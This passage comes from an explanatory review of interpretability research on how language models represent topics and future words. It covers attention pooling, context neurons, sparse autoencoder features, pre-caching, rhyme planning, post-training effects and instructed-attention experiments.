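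Jiang and colleagues also point out that the training objective does not determine which angles between vectors are meaningful. They argue that gradient descent partly makes up for this by tending towards solutions in which independent concepts lie almost at right angles. This is a claim about how training usually turns out, and it does not follow from the need to predict well. The objective constrains the format of earlier layers even less, because later layers can convert one format into another before the model computes its final scores.

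The argument from prediction therefore gives much better support to the claim that a model represents the topic of a text than to the claim that it represents the topic *strongly*. It takes only 19 independent numbers to describe a mixture of 20 topics, and a residual stream has thousands of dimensions. A model could store those numbers precisely and use them for every word it predicts, even if they made up only a small part of each activation.

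## How a model builds the topic from the words it has read

In the gardening and finance example, each word multiplied the odds of gardening by a fixed ratio: 10 for "soil", 4 for "plant" and 1 for "the". Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, which suits a transformer because each of its components adds its result to the residual stream. "Soil" contributes 2.30 and "plant" 1.39, which sum to 3.69, the logarithm of 40. The two words are at different positions, so attention heads have to bring their contributions together at the position where the model makes its prediction. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the MLPs then do most of the feature extraction from what the heads have brought in.

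### How attention heads pool the evidence

The output of an attention head at position $n$ is a weighted average over the positions up to $n$:

$$o_n = \sum_{j\le n} A_{nj}\,W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, and the value matrix $W_V$ determines what the head copies from it. The weights $A_{nj}$ add up to one. The key and query matrices set these weights by comparing the vectors at positions $n$ and $j$.

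Suppose, as an idealisation, that $W_V$ copies each word's log ratio. If the head weights all words equally, its output after "soil" and "plant" is their average, 1.84, and a later layer could recover the total by multiplying by the number of words. After "the soil and the plant", the average falls to 0.74, because three uninformative words dilute it. A head that gave more weight to the informative words would avoid this. Training can therefore improve the pooling by changing what the head copies and how much weight it gives each word.

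Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, analysed both for a single-layer transformer. They used a simplified version of LDA in which every word belongs to exactly one topic, and trained the model to fill in masked words, as BERT does. To make the proofs manageable, they left out residual connections, assumed infinitely long documents, and replaced the usual loss with squared error.

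They began with equal attention weights and a separate coordinate for each word. A word's score at a masked position then depends on the entries of the value matrix $W_V$ that link it to the words in the document, averaged over those words. They proved that in the best value matrix, these entries are larger on average for two words from the same topic than for two words from different topics. Each gardening word in the document therefore tends to raise the scores of other gardening words. They then fixed the value matrix at this optimum and proved that the best attention weights from a word are larger for occurrences of the same word and other words from its topic than for words from different topics.

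In experiments where all the matrices started near zero and trained together, the model learned which words go together before it learned which words to attend to. The value matrix grew over the first 400 steps, while the key and query matrices barely changed. The key and query matrices then grew between steps 400 and 1,000, while the value matrix stayed roughly the same size.

The vectors that represent words before any attention takes place can also capture topic structure. When Li and colleagues kept attention uniform and trained only these vectors, the best solution gave words from the same topic more similar vectors, on average, than words from different topics. In a BERT model trained on Wikipedia, the vector for "frog" was closer to those for "toad" and "lizard" than to those for "mozart" or "algebra".

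The theorem about word vectors fixes only the sum of the similarities over each topic's words, so it also allows a solution in which each word's vector resembles only itself. This solution predicts no worse in an infinitely long document, where every word of a topic that is present has already appeared. Real documents are short, so a model predicts better if "soil" also raises the probability of gardening words that have not yet occurred.

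### Context neurons

In larger models, researchers first looked for the result of this pooling in single neurons. A neuron in an MLP computes one number, $a = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that suppresses most negative inputs, and adds $a$ times a fixed vector $u$ to the residual stream. If we ignore later layers and the model's rescaling step, the neuron therefore changes the score of token $y$ by

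$$a\,\big(u\cdot g(y)\big)$$

where $g(y)$ is again the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Adding 0.65 to the score of "bulb" while leaving that of "the" unchanged would multiply the odds of "bulb" against "the" by 1.9. This is the change that "soil" and "plant" produced in the example.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for such neurons in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes limited to a few neurons or just one. To find neurons for a text's language, they averaged each neuron's activity over whole passages from the European Parliament and tested whether a single neuron could identify the language. They did the same for programming languages and for the source of a document, such as the US Patent Office.

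Several neurons, mostly in the middle layers, were each active almost only in one context. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in Go code, but not in code written in other languages. Many programming languages use this word, so the current token alone could not identify the language. Neurons in early layers tended to respond to many unrelated short phrases, and the model identified a phrase such as "social security" from a combination of these neurons.

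Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues tested whether a model used its French neuron by setting the neuron to zero throughout a text. In the smallest model, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and had little effect on other text. In the largest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss by only 0.2%.

The larger model may depend just as much on information about whether a text is in French, despite the smaller effect. It has about 524,000 neurons, compared with 12,000 in the smallest model, so other neurons may contain the same information. The same study found that larger models sometimes use several specialised neurons for a property that a smaller model represents with one. The neurons' labels are also approximate. The French neuron fired on French names in text in other languages, and many of the code neurons did not fire inside comments.

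Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron that responds to German text in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Setting the neuron to its average value on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. The neuron directly raised the scores of common German words. It also enabled neurons in later layers that complete common three-token German sequences. These later neurons recognised the beginning of a sequence but became active only if the German neuron was also active.

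Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on the sequences studied. These sequences were chosen because they depended on the neuron, so the figure doesn't apply to German three-token sequences in general. The result does show that an estimate of the context can affect the prediction of the next word through other components. Someone who looked only at the words the neuron itself promotes would miss this effect.

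Pythia's developers saved the model at many points during training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when the neuron became useful. By the 13th checkpoint, the neuron separated German from English well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.9. Yet ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20, compared with over 10% by checkpoint 100. A probe at checkpoint 20 would therefore have found an accurate detector of German that the model hardly used. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German well, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect.

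The model had also learned to complete the German sequences before it relied on the German neuron to do so, and its predictions barely improved as this reliance grew. Quirke and colleagues could not fully explain this. They suggest that relying on the German neuron stops later neurons from responding to unrelated text, since a neuron that handles many short phrases may partly respond to the wrong one.

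Since 2023, work on topics has largely moved from single neurons to SAE features, which can combine many neurons. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. They also found that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries, so the lack of a feature for a rare topic is especially weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Why short, common words carry so much context

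An estimate of the topic should be especially useful after a word such as "the" or "in", which by itself gives little indication of what comes next. Zhang, Lin and Li (2025) examined such positions in *Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens*. Linguists distinguish function words, such as articles and prepositions, from content words, which carry most of the meaning. The paper approximates this distinction by classing the 122 most frequent tokens as function tokens and all others as content tokens. The function tokens make up 40% of the text in the sample and include punctuation and digits, but also "people" and "time".

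To see how hard each kind of prediction is, they trained two models from scratch and split the loss by the current and the next token. The smaller model had 1.5 billion parameters and only two layers, and the larger had 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

| Current token → next token | Loss, 1.5B model | Loss, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 |
| Content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 |
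| Function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 |
| Content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 |

Predicting a content token after a function token was the hardest task for both models. Zhang, Lin and Li argue that this difficulty forces a model to combine the most predictive features of the context at function tokens. The losses are consistent with this but can't show it, because a high loss could also come from words that no context would help predict.

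To see what the activations contain, they built a graph that links tokens to SAE features. They ran about five million tokens of text through Gemma 2 9B and decomposed the activations at three layers, using SAEs with about a million ($2^{20}$) features each. They linked a token to a feature if the feature was active on that token at least once. The following table gives the share of features linked to at least one of the most frequent tokens.

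| Tokens included | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 23.2% | 51.3% | 37.2% |
| Full stop and comma | 32.0% | 62.5% | 49.8% |
| Ten most frequent tokens | 48.5% | 76.5% | 68.3% |

Ten tokens with almost no topic of their own activated about three quarters of the features in the middle of the network, partly because these tokens are so common. A full stop occurs roughly 100,000 times in five million tokens, and each occurrence is another chance to activate a new feature. A rare noun could not activate half a million features even if its activations varied just as much.

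The difference between the layers is harder to attribute to frequency, because the text was the same for all three. The share for the full stop more than doubled from layer 9 to layer 20, which fits the idea that the vector at a full stop comes to depend much more on the text before it. But the SAE at layer 20 might also activate more features per token, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

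Individual prompts show the mechanism more clearly. In one about J.K. Rowling, the token "in" reactivated the features for the author and for locations, suppressed a feature for French, and activated one for England before the model predicted "Britain". By contrast, "Harry" activated a Harry Potter feature. In another prompt, Zhang, Lin and Li asked the model to answer in Chinese and name the capital of Russia. Features for speaking Chinese and for Russia became active on the words "Chinese" and "Russia", and again on later tokens such as "the" and a line break. When the prompt asked about the UK instead, the same function tokens activated a UK feature.

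They also activated the Russia feature at only the last line break in a prompt. When the prompt asked where Mount Fuji is, the model answered "Russia" instead of its usual "Japan". When the prompt asked for a university, the model answered "Moscow State University", so the feature did more than promote one word. These interventions show that such features can direct an answer, but not that function tokens are special, because the last position determines the next word whichever token is there.

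Other studies support a special role for function tokens more directly. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) measured how well one can reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, articles, prepositions and punctuation gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that inserting commas between clauses improved models' predictions more than inserting comparable content tokens did. The benefit depended on placing the commas at grammatical boundaries and was not explained simply by having more function tokens. This suggests that models may use the end of a clause to collect what the clause was about, which is a narrower claim than the one about all frequent tokens.

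### Features that last and features that follow the word

A feature for plant biology should stay active through a paragraph on photosynthesis, while a feature for plural nouns should switch on and off from word to word. Ordinary SAE training doesn't account for this difference, because it treats each token's activation separately. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why so many SAE features describe superficial patterns, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

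They divided the features of an SAE into two groups. The first 20% had to reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, and the remaining features reconstructed what was left. They then added a term to the loss that makes the first group change slowly. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the activity of these features at token $t$ of text $i$, and let $s$ be the cosine similarity. The added loss includes

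$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a matching term with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low if the features at one token resemble those at the previous token of the same text more than those from the other $N-1$ texts. Features that never changed at all would satisfy a simple demand for stability, but they would do badly here, because they could not distinguish the texts.

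Bhalla and colleagues trained these temporal SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B and compared them with Matryoshka SAEs, which also have two groups of features but are not trained to keep them stable. To measure stability, they took the largest change in each active feature between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. Lower values mean steadier features.

| Model | SAE | Jump, first group | Jump, second group | Variance explained |
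|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Temporal | 0.09 | 0.17 | 94% |
| Pythia 160M | Matryoshka | 0.12 | 0.13 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Temporal | 0.10 | 0.15 | 75% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.15 | 0.12 | 75% |

The two methods had almost the same average jump across all features, 0.13 and 0.14 on Gemma. The temporal SAE therefore separated steady features from changeable ones without making the features steadier overall. It also explained nearly as much of the variance as the other method.

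The first group's steadiness is expected, because the training rewards it. The group also represents subjects, which is more informative because the SAE never received subject labels. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the SAE features to identify the subject category of questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. They trained other probes to identify which question a token came from and what part of speech it was. The temporal SAE did significantly better than the other SAEs on subjects and on identifying the question, with little or no loss on parts of speech. Identifying the question is close to what the training rewards, so the result for subjects is better evidence.

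Another test used four texts joined together: a biology question, a letter from Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a question about abelian groups. Most of the strongest features changed at the boundaries between texts and stayed fairly steady within each one. Some continued to fire in later, unrelated texts, so a model's estimate of the topic can persist after the subject changes.

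Strongly raising a feature from an ordinary SAE often made the model repeat a particular token. But when Bhalla and colleagues raised a feature from the first group of the temporal SAE, the generated text moved towards the feature's subject and remained more coherent.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even in ordinary SAEs, which get no reward for stability, features persisted longer in natural text than in the same kind of text with its order shuffled. This suggests that slow features don't exist only because training rewarded stability. The paper's method gives each feature its own timescale instead of dividing features into two groups. This seems more realistic, because a text's language may stay the same for a whole book, its subject for a chapter, and the person under discussion for two sentences.

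### Similar features are hard to tell apart

Two features with almost the same label can differ in how much they depend on context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features of Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to the word "coffee" whatever surrounded it. Another, for topics related to coffee, responded to "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". This second feature's response to a word depended on the subject of the surrounding text, as we would expect of an estimate of the topic.

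The labels, which a language model had written, did not reliably reveal such differences. One feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink was poison, but not to "coffee" alone. Another, labeled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin".

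They found five coffee features in layer 18 alone. For each one, they chose ten words or phrases that closely matched its label, such as "WiFi" for a feature about cafés and coffee culture. If the labels described real differences, each feature should have responded most strongly, relative to its own maximum, to its own list. But the matching feature was the most active of the five on only two of the lists. On the list for "coffee-related experiences", three other features scored higher than the one with that label.

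The test is small, and it uses isolated phrases, which puts features that need context at a disadvantage. Ronge and colleagues also chose examples to expose weaknesses, so their results don't show how common such failures are. They did reproduce the basic finding that SAE features can pick out a subject in several languages and steer the model's output. So there is stronger evidence that the model represents coffee than that any one of the five features represents coffee culture specifically.

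The features also depend on how researchers train the SAE. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features. A reading of topical activation is therefore more trustworthy if it combines several related features or recurs in a second SAE than if it relies on one feature whose name fits the topic.

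## Why a model stores information the next word does not need

A coffee feature that is active after "cup of" helps a model predict the next word. Activations also contain information that does not help predict the next word, which next-word prediction does not seem to explain. People sometimes call the concepts in a model's activations a byproduct of next-word prediction, but "byproduct" can mean three things here.

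Information the next word does not need can still help a model predict that word. An estimate of the topic is one example, and information about a later word can be another. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if "accountant" follows and "a" if "bookkeeper" does, so a model predicts the article better if it already has information about the noun.

A model can also store information that is useful only for later words. Suppose a letter contains the sentence "Our booking code is K7Q, and we arrive on Friday." At "K7Q", a record that these characters are the booking code hardly helps the model predict "and". But if the writer later asks the hotel to quote the code, the record lets the model find the right characters.

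Stored information can also be residue, which helps predict neither the next word nor later ones. Only the unembedding reads the last layer's output, because attention heads at later positions read the outputs of earlier layers. If the final vector at "K7Q" still contains the record of the booking code, that record serves no further purpose there, although it was useful a few layers earlier.

### How later words train earlier activations

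The loss on a text is the sum of the losses at all its positions. Write $L_j$ for the loss on the prediction at position $j$, and $h_{\ell,t}$ for the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Attention heads at later positions can read $h_{\ell,t}$, so a change in this activation can affect every later prediction as well as the one at $t$. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights that produce the activation, is therefore

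$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} + \sum_{j>t}\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The term before the sum trains the model to store information in $h_{\ell,t}$ that helps predict the next word, while the sum trains it to store information that helps predict later words. Positions before $t$ do not appear because $h_{\ell,t}$ cannot affect their predictions. The sum is zero at the last layer.

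Training can lead a model to store information even when doing so makes the next prediction slightly worse. Suppose that storing the booking code takes up capacity and so raises the loss on the next word by 0.001 nats. If one letter in fifty mentions the code again, and having stored it then lowers the loss by 3 nats, the average reduction is 0.06 nats, sixty times the increase.

A transformer also computes the activations at each word from only that word and the words before it, so a question at the end of a paragraph cannot change the activations at earlier words. The positions after the question could compute the information required to answer it directly from the earlier words, but each position has only a fixed number of layers in which to do so. If earlier positions have already computed some of that information, later ones can use the results.

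### Facts that a model retrieves before the question

Factual statements are a clear example of this order of events. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". When the model processes "Music", it has not yet read that the sentence is about ownership. The study used about 1,200 prompts for each of two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and included only prompts that the model completed correctly.

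They read each activation much as the logit lens does and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They measured what share of these tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last token of the subject's name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at other positions. The name alone did not explain this, because the average of its tokens' input vectors gave a share of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

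For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's top tokens included "football", "quarterback" and "retired". For "Iron Man", GPT-2's included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The associations can be loose. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2 produced "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Geva and colleagues traced most of this material to the MLPs in early layers. To test whether the model used the subject's activations, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. In about 70% of cases, attention heads in the upper layers extracted the answer. So the model first retrieves many facts about the subject, and later positions select the one that fits the rest of the sentence.

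This also affects where to look for a concept. If a model stores associations with flowers at the word "flowers" in a prompt, later positions can retrieve them when needed, so flower features need not stay active during the answer about the Eiffel Tower. The Ember test examined only that answer.

But the model may store these facts to predict the next word rather than later ones. After "Joe Montana", the next word might be "retired" or "threw", so the fact that he played football is useful immediately. The measure also favours such information, because it ranks tokens by how strongly the activation would promote them if it went straight to the output. Separating the two explanations requires changing how the model learns.

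### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named the two explanations in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* A model is pre-caching if it computes information for use in later predictions, even though that information is irrelevant to the present one. It is leaving breadcrumbs if the information that helps most with the present prediction also happens to help with later ones.

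They tested this with myopic training, which drops the sum over later positions from the gradient above, so training doesn't reward an activation for helping a later prediction. A myopic model can still read earlier positions as usual, but any benefit later predictions get from those activations comes from breadcrumbs. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

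They first built a task that makes pre-caching valuable. Each position $n$ receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is on (equal to 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise off (0). The model has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer is the current number if the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the ten previous numbers if it is on. The sine of the current number is never used in the current answer. But a two-layer transformer can solve the task easily if every position computes the sine of its own number in the first layer, because the second layer then only has to add the sines up. Otherwise, one position has to compute all ten sines at once.

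The table gives the losses divided by $p$. On this scale, a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26.

| Probability that the switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Models with ordinary training nearly solved the task, while those with myopic training did little or no better than always outputting zero. Linear probes found the current number's sine in the ordinary models after the first layer. The probes could not have computed it themselves, because a number and the sine of ten times that number have almost no linear relationship in this task. The model computed the sine even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which left a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions would need it.

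The experiment also produced a clear example of residue. After the second layer, the activation still contained the current number's sine, although no later position could read it there and the unembedding did not use it.

The result was different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 64-token passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model with no access to earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, although its activations were not trained to help predict later words.

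They also trained a model to use the ordinary model's earlier activations while optimising only its own next-word predictions. Its loss was 3.26, 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so storing information for later words seems to reduce the ordinary model's next-word accuracy very little. Most of the information that one position left for another in these models was "breadcrumbs", meaning that it was already useful for predicting the next word. However, the passages were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for information that becomes useful much later.

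In a further test on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the myopia gap grew with model size. These runs started from checkpoints that had already been through ordinary training, so they don't show how well a large model would do if it were trained myopically from the start.

### How training produces features that the next word does not need

A myopia gap measures the value of pre-caching for a whole model, but it doesn't show where a particular feature came from. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, developed a method for individual features. They split the gradient on the model's weights into three parts:

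- The direct part runs through the activation to the prediction at the same position.
- The pre-cached part runs through the activation to predictions at later positions.
- The shared part does not run through that activation at all.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can compute a feature at a position where the next word does not need it. If a computation helps at position 40, training strengthens the weights that perform it, and these weights then perform it at position 5 too, whether or not it is useful there.

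To measure the three parts, they trained a model and used linear probes to find the directions of its features. They then trained it again with the same random seed and data order, and recorded how far each part of the gradient moved the model towards its final representation of each feature.

One test case was a model that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Some squares affect which moves are legal next, and others make no difference until later, if at all. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to the representation of a square. Positive numbers mean that the part helped.

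| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, as expected, for squares that did not matter to the next move. The model still represented these squares, though less accurately than the others, probably more because of shared weights than because of pre-caching. Some of this information becomes useful later in the game, so a feature can help with later predictions even if training produced it mainly because the same computation was useful elsewhere.

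Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap on language than Wu and colleagues had found with GPT-2. Their tiny models, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 nats with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Pre-caching may help more on these stories, but the two studies also blocked the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues still let the loss at a later position train the matrices that read earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after the key and value matrices, so those matrices would not learn from later losses how to read earlier words. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from worse reading of earlier activations rather than worse storage.

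Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple syntax did not need pre-caching. The feature that did rely on pre-caching was a token's position in the original story, which the model had to infer because it was given only an extract. This position is more like topic than grammar is, because it concerns the whole text.

Retraining a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, would have taken too much compute, so the researchers removed one SAE feature at a time at a single token and compared the effect on the next prediction with the total effect on later ones. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between these two effects were more often about code and other formal material.

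They also trained a linear map to predict words up to five positions ahead from the model's activations. If pre-caching explained why such predictions work, the map should have relied most on features with large effects on later words, but it relied on them less. Being able to read a future word from an activation is therefore weak evidence that the model stored anything to help predict that word, because the features that help predict neighbouring words overlap so much.

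### Rhymes that a model prepares a line ahead

Rhyming verse is a better test of storage, because the end of one line restricts how the next line can end but has little to do with the words right after it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

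Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of that line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" at the line break changed the final word, but doing so at any other position had no effect.

The features also influenced the words leading up to the end of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted comparisons such as "like a", and suppressing them led to a different transition that fit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

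Training can reward a plan for the rhyme before the line's final word. A human poet who plans to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to lead up to it, so a good guess at the rhyme improves a model's predictions of those words too. The guess helps little with the first word of the line and more with each word after that.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan ahead. They also say that the examples they present are cases where their method worked, and that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

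Later tests on open models found less planning but clear evidence of storage. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a representation of a future word counts as planning only if it causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the preceding words so that the word fits. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at the word "Texas" could cause the model to produce "Austin", but it would probably not affect "is", so it would count as storage and not as a plan.

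The tests used Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the accountant example, the 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" that led it to choose "an", and removing such features made this choice less likely. Information about a later word thus helped the model predict the next one. Only the largest model chose "an" reliably, and the two smallest always predicted "a".

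Replacing the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line with those for another sound made the largest models produce the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. Without any intervention, they rhymed correctly in about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, so the models had not planned the second line around the sound. The rhyme features mostly stayed at the end of the first line until the second line was nearly finished. Attention heads then copied them forward, and the model used them to produce a matching word.

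Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning develops slowly partly because, during training on existing text, the model always continues from the words the human author wrote. If the model fails to predict the "an" that "accountant" requires, "an" still appears in the text, so the mistake does not make the next prediction harder.

*What's the plan?* (2026) looked for the rhyme at the line break itself and found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line with that rhyme. The feature doesn't respond to the line break after the second line, when the couplet is complete. This pattern held across 100 couplets, as we would expect if the model stores the rhyme only while it helps predict a later word. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not show the effect at line breaks.

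*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes to identify the rhyme in models of several sizes. The probes were more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the next line, and the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.38 in Gemma 3 27B. This is only a probe result, but the trend agrees with the growing myopia gap in Pythia and the improvement across Qwen-3 models. All three suggest that larger models keep more information for later words.

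### What post-training changes

So far, the model has had to predict every word of the text. The assistants that people use have also gone through post-training, which teaches a model to respond as a particular character, the Assistant. Such a model no longer needs to predict what the user will write next. If training scores only the reply, the gradient at every position in the user's message except the last loses its next-word term and keeps only the sum over later positions. Activations at those positions should then contain less about the user's next word and more about the coming reply.

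In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar hypothesis by applying the J-lens to a post-trained model and its base model, which was trained only on next-word prediction. In one prompt, a user says they took some Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". The researchers changed only the dose, from a standard 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, and examined the word "is" in that phrase, which comes well before the user's request.

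| Model | 1,000 mg | 8,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained | safely, safe, maximum | unsafe, dangerous, WARNING |
| Base | pain, now, feels | pain, now, feels |

The post-trained model's activations contained an assessment of whether the dose was safe while it was reading the user's sentence, though nobody had asked for one. The readings from the base model's activations were about the local context, whatever the dose.

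Another test used nine messages in which the user mentions a bereavement while asking for practical help, such as how to preserve a late relative's letters. The researchers looked for "sorry", "loss", "grief" and "sympathy" in the J-lens readings. The base and post-trained models both wrote sympathetic replies, and these words ranked at the top in both models during the reply. In the post-trained model, they also ranked at or near the top while it was still reading the message, more so than in the base model. So post-training seems to have changed when the concepts become active more than whether the model can produce them.

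The test used only nine messages, and each message's score was the best rank that any of the words reached anywhere in it. Scoring this way makes good scores more likely for both models, so the difference between the models is more informative than the ranks themselves. The base model may also have represented the danger of 8,000 mg in a form that the J-lens does not detect.

These results fit the gradient explanation, but they don't test it directly. Post-training also changes what the model says and how it treats users, and either change could make sympathy or safety prominent earlier. A direct test would compare two models with the same post-training, except that one is still trained to predict the user's words.

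Post-training also affects concepts about the Assistant's own replies. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to play one of 40 characters and also used 12 long conversations in which the Assistant gradually drifted away from its usual behaviour. In the post-trained model, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, but not when the model was playing its usual character. They never ranked highly in the base model. The word "disclaimer" appeared in none of the conversations, so the lens was not picking it up from the text.

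In another test, the researchers found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or lower food costs, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in the J-lens readings immediately afterwards, much more so than in the base model or when the reply began with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, so a concept the prompt didn't ask about can be prominent in the activations without appearing in the reply.

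## What happens when a model is told to think about something

Sympathy in the bereavement test and "BUT" after a rejected option became active because the conversation made them relevant, although nobody asked the model for them. A prompt can also tell the model to think about a concept unrelated to its task while it does the task. Instructed attention is the activity that this instruction adds. It is present, on a given measure, if the concept's reading is higher than it would be if the prompt contained the same word without the instruction. Attention heads probably help to produce the effect, but the term does not refer to them.

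### Copying one thing while thinking about another

Most experiments on this follow a design by Lindsey. The prompt asks the model to write out only a fixed sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing. A comparison prompt tells it not to think about aquariums. The researcher reads the activations only on the tokens of the copied sentence and measures their cosine similarity with the concept vector for aquariums.

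The sentence about a painting has nothing to do with aquariums, and the model writes the same words under both prompts, so the copied text can't cause a difference between the readings. The difference could still come from the prompt, because attention heads at every position in the copy can attend to the word "aquariums" a line or two earlier.

If $r$ is the average reading on the copied sentence, the rise over a prompt that never mentions aquariums has two parts:

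$$r_{\text{think}} - r_{\text{none}} = (r_{\text{think}} - r_{\text{don't}}) + (r_{\text{don't}} - r_{\text{none}})$$

The "think" and "don't think" prompts both contain the word, so its presence cannot explain the difference between them. The difference between the "don't think" prompt and one that never mentions the word combines the effect of the word's presence with any effect of the prohibition.

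Even the difference between "think" and "don't think" could have a topical explanation. When someone in a story or a chat asks another person to think about aquariums, aquariums are likely to come up again, more so than after a request not to think about them. A model that is good at estimating topics should reflect this difference whether or not it can follow an instruction about its own activations.

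### The effect in Claude models

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and used the readings for unrelated words as a baseline. At a layer about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1, the reading for aquariums was high when the model was told to think about them and slightly above zero when it was told not to. In 16 random pairings of words and sentences, the readings spiked on particular tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones.

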